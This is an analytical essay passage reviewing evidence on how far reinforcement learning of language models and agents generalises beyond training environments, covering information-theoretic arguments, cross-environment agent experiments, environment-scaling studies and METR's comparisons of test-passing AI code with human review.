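A week after the Sutskever interview, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used the companies' purchases of training environments as evidence about their models. Training models beforehand to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, without having to rehearse every program they might one day use. If models won't soon learn this way, human-level AI is not close.

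One reply is that the training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn better. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so companies that train models for that skill must expect the models themselves to need it.

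Another reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular workplace. A biologist he met at a dinner had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel objected that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the same biologist has other small tasks the next day. A human worker is valuable because nobody has to set up training for each new laboratory or task.

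This second reply weakens Patel's inference more than he allows. A company might buy a spreadsheet environment because its model cannot learn spreadsheets on the job, or because it wants the model to be fast and reliable from the first day, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. Patel was still stressing the role of data in June 2026, when he wrote in *The sample efficiency black hole* that recent progress seemed to come more from wider and better training data than from models learning more from each example.

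Some people who had built reasoning models shared these doubts. Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on its reasoning models and announced his departure on January 5, 2026, as Core Memory reported. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of an interview that month, he sees almost no limit to how good a model can become at what its developers train it for, but suspects that its performance on anything else is "probably not that great".

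Tworek says each new release is better mostly because of more computation and new data aimed at the last model's weaknesses, a method he called powerful but slow. He leans towards the view that better generalisation needs a new approach, though it might still emerge with more RL. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him on his main worry, which is that models have no good way to update their knowledge when an attempt goes wrong. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before moving to the coding company Cursor, also holds that RL does not generalise beyond what it trains on, according to Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*.

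Tworek and Nair had seen training data that outsiders had not, so their judgement deserves some weight. But neither gave measurements in these interviews, and both had left OpenAI.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a reason to expect weak generalisation. It compares how many bits of information the two main kinds of training give a model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

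In text prediction, the model receives the correct token at every position. Identifying one token out of the 50,000 to 100,000 in a model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits. But a model trained on a lot of text can often predict the next token, so the correct answer gives it less information. Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of training.

In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, each rollout provides at most one bit of information, which comes at the end. AI companies don't usually publish the lengths of their rollouts, but Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable figure for the first reasoning models and a million for the longest software tasks. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for the first reasoning models and 0.000001 for the longest software tasks. Text prediction provides 30,000 times as much information per token as the former and 3 million times as much as the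 latter.

One bit is the maximum. Patel, in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, gives the average information in a pass-or-fail result when the model succeeds with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If success is 1% likely, the first term is 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 and the second is 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014, for a total of 0.08 bits. A failure provides almost no information because it was expected. A success provides 6.64 bits but happens only once in a hundred rollouts. The last column of the table assumes rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

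| Chance of success | Bits per rollout | Tokens generated per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 |

The formula does not include the length of the rollout, so the final grade provides no more information after a million tokens of work than after ten.

Patel's essay also suggested that RL gives more information per example than text prediction once the model is right more than half the time. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website corrected this. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Learning the right token gives 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether the most likely token was right gives 1 bit. Knowing the right token is enough to tell whether the guess was right, so the pass-or-fail result can never give more information.

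Ord notes several limits to the calculation. It gives an upper bound on what a model can learn, not the amount it does learn. A grader that awards partial credit can provide more than one bit. Information also varies in value, since success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment teaches little.

### High cost or poor transfer

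RL can improve a model a lot with little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold over 10,400 training steps, which produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If each rollout was graded only as right or wrong, the whole run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Ord estimates that text prediction gets that much information from 1.8 million tokens.

Ord guesses that the shortage limits the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. RL would make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on, but the many other abilities that used to improve alongside them would improve less. He recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually interfered with learning another. GPT-3 and GPT-4, by contrast, had abilities that their developers had not known about before release.

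The history fits, but the number of bits doesn't explain it. What the model learns depends on the tasks, even though a thousand rollouts on one kind of puzzle can carry as many bits as a thousand spread over a hundred kinds of work. The CoinRun experiments come close to testing this directly, because every agent trained for equally long with the same kind of reward. The deeper network mastered its training levels whether there were 100 or 16,000, but it did well on new levels only after training on the larger set. The variety of levels made the difference, and the amount of information probably varied little.

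In the experiments by Chu, Huan and their colleagues, fine-tuning often transferred worse than RL and damaged older skills as well, even though it gives the model information at every token. This is further evidence against the idea that dense information produces broad ability.

Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the content of the information that text prediction and RL provide. Most of the information in text prediction is irrelevant to whether a model can do a given task, whereas the few bits from RL bear directly on it, which would explain why a model can improve noticeably within ten training steps. In Millidge's experience, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, which like text prediction supplies information at every token, works less well than RL.

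On this view, abilities become jagged because companies reward some tasks and not others. Millidge doubts that text prediction generalises especially far either. He thinks it appears to because ordinary text contains so many different tasks that most others are similar to at least one of them. He calls the explanation speculative, but it fits the CoinRun results better than one based on the number of bits.

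Getting little information from each rollout raises the cost of RL, which can limit the variety of training tasks. If a model needs many long rollouts to learn from each task, a fixed budget covers fewer tasks and probably fewer subjects. RL also depends on a good starting model, because a few bits of information can correct a model that can almost do a task but cannot teach it a language from scratch. Millidge gives this dependence as the reason mid-training has become so important.

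Patel's essay on information also proposes a different cause of poor transfer. A model may solve a problem by thinking through the best approach, or by matching it to a familiar type and applying the usual method. If both solutions pass, the grader rewards them equally, and the familiar method gradually displaces the other because the model tries it more often. Adding more similar tasks would not help, but adding tasks on which the usual method fails might, provided that the model sometimes tries the more general approach.

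### The case for many more environments

Mechanize's founders accept that RL has generalised poorly, and attribute this to training on too few varied environments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare current RL with language models before 2020, when developers trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on far more text, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The founders expect RL to bring a similar ability to adapt to new tasks once models train on thousands of varied environments.

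Barnett and colleagues estimate the amount of practice by how long people would need to do the same tasks. By their count, DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. Its RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using as much computation for RL as frontier developers then used for text prediction would take about a thousand times more operations, and therefore some 6,000 years of tasks. They round this to 10,000 years, about as much human work as went into Windows Server 2008.

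Their starting figure is probably too high, since DeepSeek's own list of reasoning problems for RL has about 88,000 problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person less than a year, and the same calculation would then give about 800 years instead of 10,000. Both totals are far more than DeepSeek used. If a typical task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years of work would be 11 million tasks and would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion at the prices Barber and Denain report.

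Barnett and colleagues therefore want to draw tasks from existing software, as text prediction draws on existing writing. In their proposal, called replication training, the model writes its own version of a program from a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether the two behave identically. Replicating a large program requires careful reading, recovery from earlier mistakes and steady work over a long period, all of which would be useful in other tasks.

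Niederman and colleagues describe a later experiment at Mechanize that shows one difficulty. They gave models 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, with a perfect version available for comparison. The models tested whether games started but never played them, so their emulators worked well at the start screen and badly afterwards. A grader can detect this failure, and training might correct it, but success would still only show that the models can build software to a precise specification. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training would make a model good at management or planning outside software. Their company sells environments, so it gains if developers accept the argument.

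Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar comparison in February 2026, in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a rough statistical prediction that nobody had trained it to make. Amodei thinks RL is at the same stage, having started with mathematics contests and moved on to code, then to many other tasks.

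Patel repeated his December objection, asking Amodei why anyone would build environments for particular programs if models will learn as they work. Amodei answered that Anthropic wanted enough variety for the model to generalise and was not trying to cover every skill, just as nobody had tried to show a model every possible sentence. He said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He gave no figures, and he was less sure about work such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

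Text on the internet covers most of what people do because they wrote it for their own reasons, whereas environments cover only what someone decided to build and was able to grade. Variety may therefore grow more slowly than the number of tasks. For this reason, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that developers should vary the rules by which environments work, not just add tasks under the same rules.

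In a comment published with *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader offers another reply to Patel. Varied environments might teach a model to handle unfamiliar situations and take notes as it works, so that it could learn on the job without changing its parameters. Even if models need a thousand times more data than a person, a company running tens of thousands of copies could collect that data, build the environments automatically and still have its models learn a new job faster than people do. This would not work for tasks that nobody can repeat thousands of times, such as winning a war.

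Dubois gives the most detailed account from inside a laboratory of how skills spread. In his view, training on one task improves performance on another when both depend on the same underlying ability, even if their subjects differ. A model that is good at mathematics contests will probably be good at programming contests. A model can become excellent at C++ with very little RL on it, because its earlier training data already included a great deal of C++. Weaknesses spread in the same way, and a model that doesn't admit ignorance in one field usually doesn't in others.

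But Dubois doesn't think success in contests makes a model good at everything. A consultant has to work out what the client wants and find the relevant facts before starting to reason, and contests don't train those skills because their problems contain all the information needed to solve them. Training can also make a model worse at something related. If a user mistypes a file name, a model trained to follow instructions exactly may change the wrong file, whereas a person would have noticed the typo.

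This agrees with the experiments on open models, where training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other but helped little in law or finance. It also suggests choosing environments by the kind of problem they pose, since ten subjects with complete, well-defined problems might add less than one in which the model has to work out what the problem is.

### What outsiders cannot see

We can't tell how far a frontier model's skills transfer to new tasks without knowing what it trained on. For example, OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in on details and reasoning about them, and the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. If that is right, o3 combined its knowledge of places with reasoning and tool use that it had practised on other tasks. But OpenAI has not published the list of training tasks that would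 confirm SemiAnalysis's account.

The same firm reported that OpenAI's gains from o1 to GPT-5 came on top of a single base model, GPT-4o. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) take this as evidence of how much RL can achieve. But this evidence doesn't separate transfer from direct training, because OpenAI was adding new kinds of tasks over the same period. Dubois says that the company chooses which fields to work on next. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the large general models are good at code partly because their developers train them on so much of it.

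Even the suppliers know little about the training mix. Barber and Denain found that suppliers often cannot tell whether a customer uses an environment for RL or to collect successful attempts for fine-tuning. Exclusive contracts and environments built in-house hide more of the mix. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that a company trained for a surprising skill, or tell whether a gap exists because training failed to transfer or because it had hardly begun.

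The purchases fit both Patel's view and Amodei's. If Amodei is right, a model trained on a hundred kinds of office software should need little or no training on the next one, whereas if Patel is right, its developer will have to buy an environment for that one too. A developer could check this by keeping some environments out of training, as researchers have done with open models, whose training they control.

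## Agents moved into unfamiliar environments

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a single answer. An agent, a model that acts over many steps and sees the result of each, has more to adjust to in a new environment, because the subject, the way information appears and the available actions may all be new. In early 2026, two research groups trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Both measured large improvements in the training environment, but in the other environments one group measured small average gains and the other measured mostly losses.

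### One training environment, four unfamiliar ones

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items as in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms to reach or pick up objects.

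The researchers trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, each in a different environment, and tested every copy in all five. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts per task. Bold scores are from the environment the copy trained in.

| Tested in | No RL | Trained in WebShop | Trained in SearchQA | Trained in TextCraft | Trained in ALFWorld | Trained in BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
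| WebShop | 28.59 | **86.50** | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | **46.12** | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | **80.88** | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | **92.00** | 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | **88.79** |
| Average gain outside the training environment | | +4.75 | +5.91 | +6.65 | +3.13 | −3.23 |

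Training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it practised and 3.4 points in the held-out environments. The corresponding gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were 50.7 and 3.3 points. Fifteen of the larger model's 20 held-out scores rose, but over 60% of the total gain on them came from BabyAI, where the model already did best before training. The average gain in the other four held-out environments was 1.7 points.

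The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. Both environments reward good searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. The copy trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

Training on BabyAI did the most harm, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, so Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, and the larger model improved at TextCraft, which has no list either.

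Xi and colleagues attribute uneven transfer to differences between environments in background knowledge, observation format and available actions. TextCraft and BabyAI require little knowledge of the world, which would make skills easier to reuse there. SearchQA and ALFWorld were the hardest to transfer to. Both accept only valid actions and give little feedback on mistakes; ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." whatever the error was.

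These explanations are plausible but hard to test with five environments that differ in several ways at once. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five features the paper compares, including strict checking of actions and sparse rewards. Yet training in other environments raised the larger model's TextCraft score by 4.2 points on average and lowered its ALFWorld score by 1.4.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

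Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded, then trained copies of the model on only one kind. The table shows scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | No RL | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
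| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Practising easy tasks added 39.7 points on average, almost as much as the 45.0 from practising the hard tasks. The agent seems to learn mainly how the environment works. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for instance, the smaller model needed 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8. The researchers recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, though this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

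Agents can also handle new facts when the tools stay the same. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search agents that trained in one fictional world and then answered questions about others that shared no facts with it. Their scores held up at every level of difficulty, so they had learned to search rather than just memorised the first world.

### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues next trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average during the second round of training. This fits the earlier finding that RL causes little forgetting.

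Training in the first environment didn't give the model a lasting advantage in the second, however. The model finished an average of 2.3 points below a copy trained only in the second environment, and beat that copy in five of the 20 pairs. Adding a second training environment also did little for performance in the three environments that remained unfamiliar, where the average gain over the untrained model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment.

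Further training on BabyAI again lowered scores in other environments, especially those the model had not trained on. It reduced the WebShop score of a model trained on TextCraft from 38.30 to 23.00, but barely changed the score of a model trained on WebShop (86.50 before and 86.38 after). Scores sometimes fell in environments the model had trained on too, as when BabyAI training lowered an ALFWorld-trained model's ALFWorld score from 92.00 to 85.56. Training order also affected the results. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA produced a TextCraft score of 40.63, while the reverse order produced 25.00.

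A single model trained in all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, scored well in all of them. The two methods produced similar final scores, although long sequences caused some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn several environments without much interference, but the experiment did not test how well it would do in an environment left out of training.

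### Which training environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues at Meta asked which environment developers should train an agent in when they don't know where it will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. SciWorld's tasks are similar to ALFWorld's, but they take place in a laboratory and have more complicated steps.

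The untrained model almost never succeeded at WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained the first with a short round of RL on WebShop, and the second with SFT on expert solutions to SciWorld tasks and on the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. The table gives the second model's results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
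|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, so the "best" environment here is the one that lowered them least. Some results contradict Xi's. ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points in Xi's larger model but lowered it by 7.8 in Liu's. Liu's model had already trained on WebShop during SFT, so its score had further to fall. The two groups also used different model families, and Xi's WebShop scores include partial credit.

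Liu and colleagues explain the ranking with two properties. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. They measure it by the average number of steps in 128 attempts, counting every failure as the maximum of 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
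|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, WebShop requires less planning, and ALFWorld gives the agent much less to read. On this account, an agent that has to pick out relevant facts and plan ahead keeps abilities it can use elsewhere. Realism seems to matter less. The model solved 13.0% of SciWorld tasks after Sokoban training and 10.0% after ALFWorld training, even though ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does.

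Four environments are too few to establish this, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. The average number of steps is also a crude measure of planning. The starting model failed most tasks in every environment, so the average mainly reflects how often it failed.

Another possible explanation is that ALFWorld training changed the model more, since it produced the largest gain in the training environment. To check this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there (68.4 points) exceeded ALFWorld's (60.6). The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7. But the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, so Sokoban's advantage on that test disappeared.

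### Distracting details, mid-training and reasoning

The researchers then deliberately changed one of the two properties by adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations in about half of the training attempts, without changing the task. For example, an ALFWorld kitchen might have a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page.

Of the 15 held-out scores across both starting models, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was the same. The average improvement was 2.8 points. After WebShop training, for example, the second starting model solved 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 17.0%. But this was the only score that ended above the starting model's, so the details mostly reduced the damage from RL.

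This is better evidence than the ranking because the task stayed the same. It still doesn't show that the amount of text made the difference, since the added details also made the observations more varied. Adding random coloured blocks to the screen had similarly helped CoinRun agents with new levels.

Comparing the two starting models shows a possible effect of mid-training. The first had only the short round of RL on WebShop, while the second had SFT on three of the four environments.

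| RL environment | Test | Was the test environment in the SFT data? | Change without SFT | Change with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

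SFT protected performance in the environments it covered, even though the WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, including failed ones. SFT seems to have made the model more fragile in Sokoban, the only environment it left out. A developer that uses mid-training would therefore want to cover as many kinds of work as possible.

Step-by-step reasoning also helped preserve other abilities. When the researchers trained and tested the model without it, most held-out scores fell. The largest drop was on WebShop after ALFWorld training, from 30.5% to 1.0%. In the training environment, reasoning sometimes made no difference or slightly lowered the score. For example, one model reached 77% on ALFWorld without reasoning and 73% with it. An agent can evidently score well in one environment through shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

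### Hundreds of environments

Frontier developers train in many environments at once, so the effect of adding environments is a better guide to their models than the effect of choosing one environment over another. The argument for buying thousands of environments depends on this effect. Zhang and colleagues formalize the aim using V(E), an agent's performance in environment E. Training on more tasks in one environment E₀ can raise V(E₀), but a general agent needs a high average V(E) across all the environments it might encounter.

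In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this on single-answer reasoning problems. They wrote 400 programs, each of which generates endless problems of one type, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and checks the answers. A program makes its problems harder once the model solves 90% of the hardest ones in use. The researchers set aside 50 types for testing and trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 other types.

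Every model did better on the 50 held-out problem types as the number of training types grew. Since even one program can generate unlimited problems, a shortage of problems can't explain the difference. CoinRun and Procgen had shown the same for game levels, but here the tests used problem types that the models had never practised.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a later version of the ProRL model that was no longer improving much on its original training data. Training on all 400 types raised its average on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original data, which already covered several subjects, raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

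In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments for agents that simulate services such as shops and travel sites, each with a database and about 35 tools. This cost about $57 per hundred environments, whereas Barber and Denain report $20,000 for a copy of a single website. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, though the bugs blocked only 12 to 14% of the tasks.

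The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10, 100 or 526 of these environments. Training on 10 made the model much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfitted to those 10. Training on 100 helped substantially, and training on 526 helped more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 526 improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of using software tools, and from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

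Much of the BFCLv3 gain came from simple tasks. Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of tool calls they require, and the score rose by 26.7 points on the simplest group but only 1.1 on the hardest. The model became much better at making individual calls correctly but improved little at making long sequences of them.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 1,978 environments. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Scores jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly. Half of the gain came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The training also began with SFT on 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, but the zero-environment scores match those of plain Qwen3-8B, so some of the early rise may come from imitation.

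Two other studies report improvement with more training environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models of three sizes improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, with a smaller gain in the second step. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement between 240 and 969 simulated apps, but measured it on synthetic test apps, which differ less from the training apps than real apps do. Held-out performance keeps improving across the published range, which extends to about 2,000 environments, but more slowly after the first few hundred.

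### Why the number is a poor guide by itself

Tests by a competing group make the number of environments look less important. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared several 8-billion-parameter models, all starting from Qwen3-8B, on four outside benchmarks. One comparison model came from EnvScaler, a collection of 191 generated environments, and another was the group's reproduction of *Agent-World*.

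| Model | τ²-bench | DeepPlanning (shopping) | VitaBench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Agent World Model, 526 environments | 11.5 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| EnvScaler, 191 environments | 12.8 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 21.5 |
| Agent-World, reproduced | 9.3 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 20.5 |
| CrossEnv | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14.0 | 23.6 |

The model trained on 526 environments was no better than its starting point on any of the four. It also did worse than the model trained on 191. Yu and colleagues have an interest in their own method, but Dong and colleagues tested the same 526-environment model and got mixed results too. Its τ²-bench score rose from 26.2% to 34.4%, close to the gain that Wang's group reported, while its score on a newer version of BFCL did not improve. (The τ²-bench scores in the table are lower partly because they include banking tasks.)

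Wang and colleagues found that EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model gained 13 points on τ²-bench but lost 17 on BFCLv3, and they suggest that EnvScaler's training tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. Even a model trained in hundreds of environments can therefore look general or narrow depending on the benchmark. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that whether adding more environments helps depends on how diverse they are.

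The kind of training task also matters. Yu and colleagues built tasks that link several services, such as booking a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. Starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model, RL on linked tasks raised the Claw-Eval score from 16.9 to 20.0, while RL on tasks within single services lowered it to 15.4. The linked tasks seem to have taught the model to use the result of one step in a later one.

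New combinations of services were still harder than familiar ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 28 points on tasks that combined services it had practised together, but by only 16 points on tasks that combined services it had practised only separately.

### What this implies for larger models

Agents with 3 to 14 billion parameters are weak by the standards of late 2026. On DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, the best small model scored 10.8, while Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.0. A large model may gain less from the general habits that small models pick up in training, because it may already search and plan well. But it may also be better at recognizing what two environments have in common, which would help it apply its training in a new one. Xi's two models gained almost equally in unfamiliar environments, but the difference between 3 and 7 billion parameters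 is too small to show whether much larger models would gain more or less.

Surge AI, which sells training environments, ran an experiment with a larger model. It trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, on a collection of office tasks in 27 categories, using supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The success rate rose by 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection. It rose by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark of similar long tasks that shares its name with the collection, by 5.3 points on τ²-bench, and by 3.5 points on BFCL-V4.

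As a share of the gain inside the collection, these gains outside it are much larger than Xi's, as we would expect if variety helps. But the model, training method and tests also differ, and the seller has a reason to publish favourable results. Even in these results, the gains were smaller on the less similar benchmarks.

Frontier training probably avoids some of the damage that Liu's group measured. It mixes many environments, uses step-by-step reasoning and starts from models with broad mid-training, all of which helped in the small experiments. Some developers also deliberately make their training environments imperfect. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL across many domains with gradually increasing noise, which made the model more robust when conditions were poor.

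But preserving old skills better doesn't show that the gains from training transfer widely. Even the unfamiliar environments in these studies mostly give the agent a clear goal, fixed tools and a result that a grader can check. A developer could add environments, see steady gains on such tests, and still not know whether its agent has become better at jobs with unclear goals.

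## Code that passes its tests and still needs cleanup

Automated tests can check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also expect a change to stick to its purpose, reuse existing code and be easy to read. Researchers can therefore grade the same change with both tests and human review to see how much of the job the tests leave out.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made such a comparison in August 2025. It had recently run a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, a surprising result given how well models were doing on programming benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two of the projects in that trial. Each task had taken the original developers 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks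 without seeing the tests the developers had written for them.

The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. There were few tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 19% to 57%. METR then read 15 of the agent's changes, after excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. None was mergeable, even though four had passed every test. The table shows how common each kind of problem was.

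| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developer took about three times as long as those 26 minutes to do the whole task, so the agent's working code still saved a good deal of effort.

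Problems other than those with core function were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing therefore seems to be weak evidence of good documentation or style, though four changes are too few to be sure. METR's staff judged the code instead of the projects' maintainers, and they call their repair times very rough. Both projects also have stricter standards than many software teams.

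### Maintainers who did not know the author

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026, this time with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. As pakodas explains in *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, the grader runs the project's own tests. A change must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

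Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, and it removed leftover debugging files from the AI-written changes.

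METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All four of the test-passing changes in its earlier comparison had that defect. The review was also less realistic because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR instead told them that the changes had passed a set of tests.

Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. They covered 27 issues, and a maintainer accepted a change for only one of those issues. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would have rejected every other change that failed the tests.

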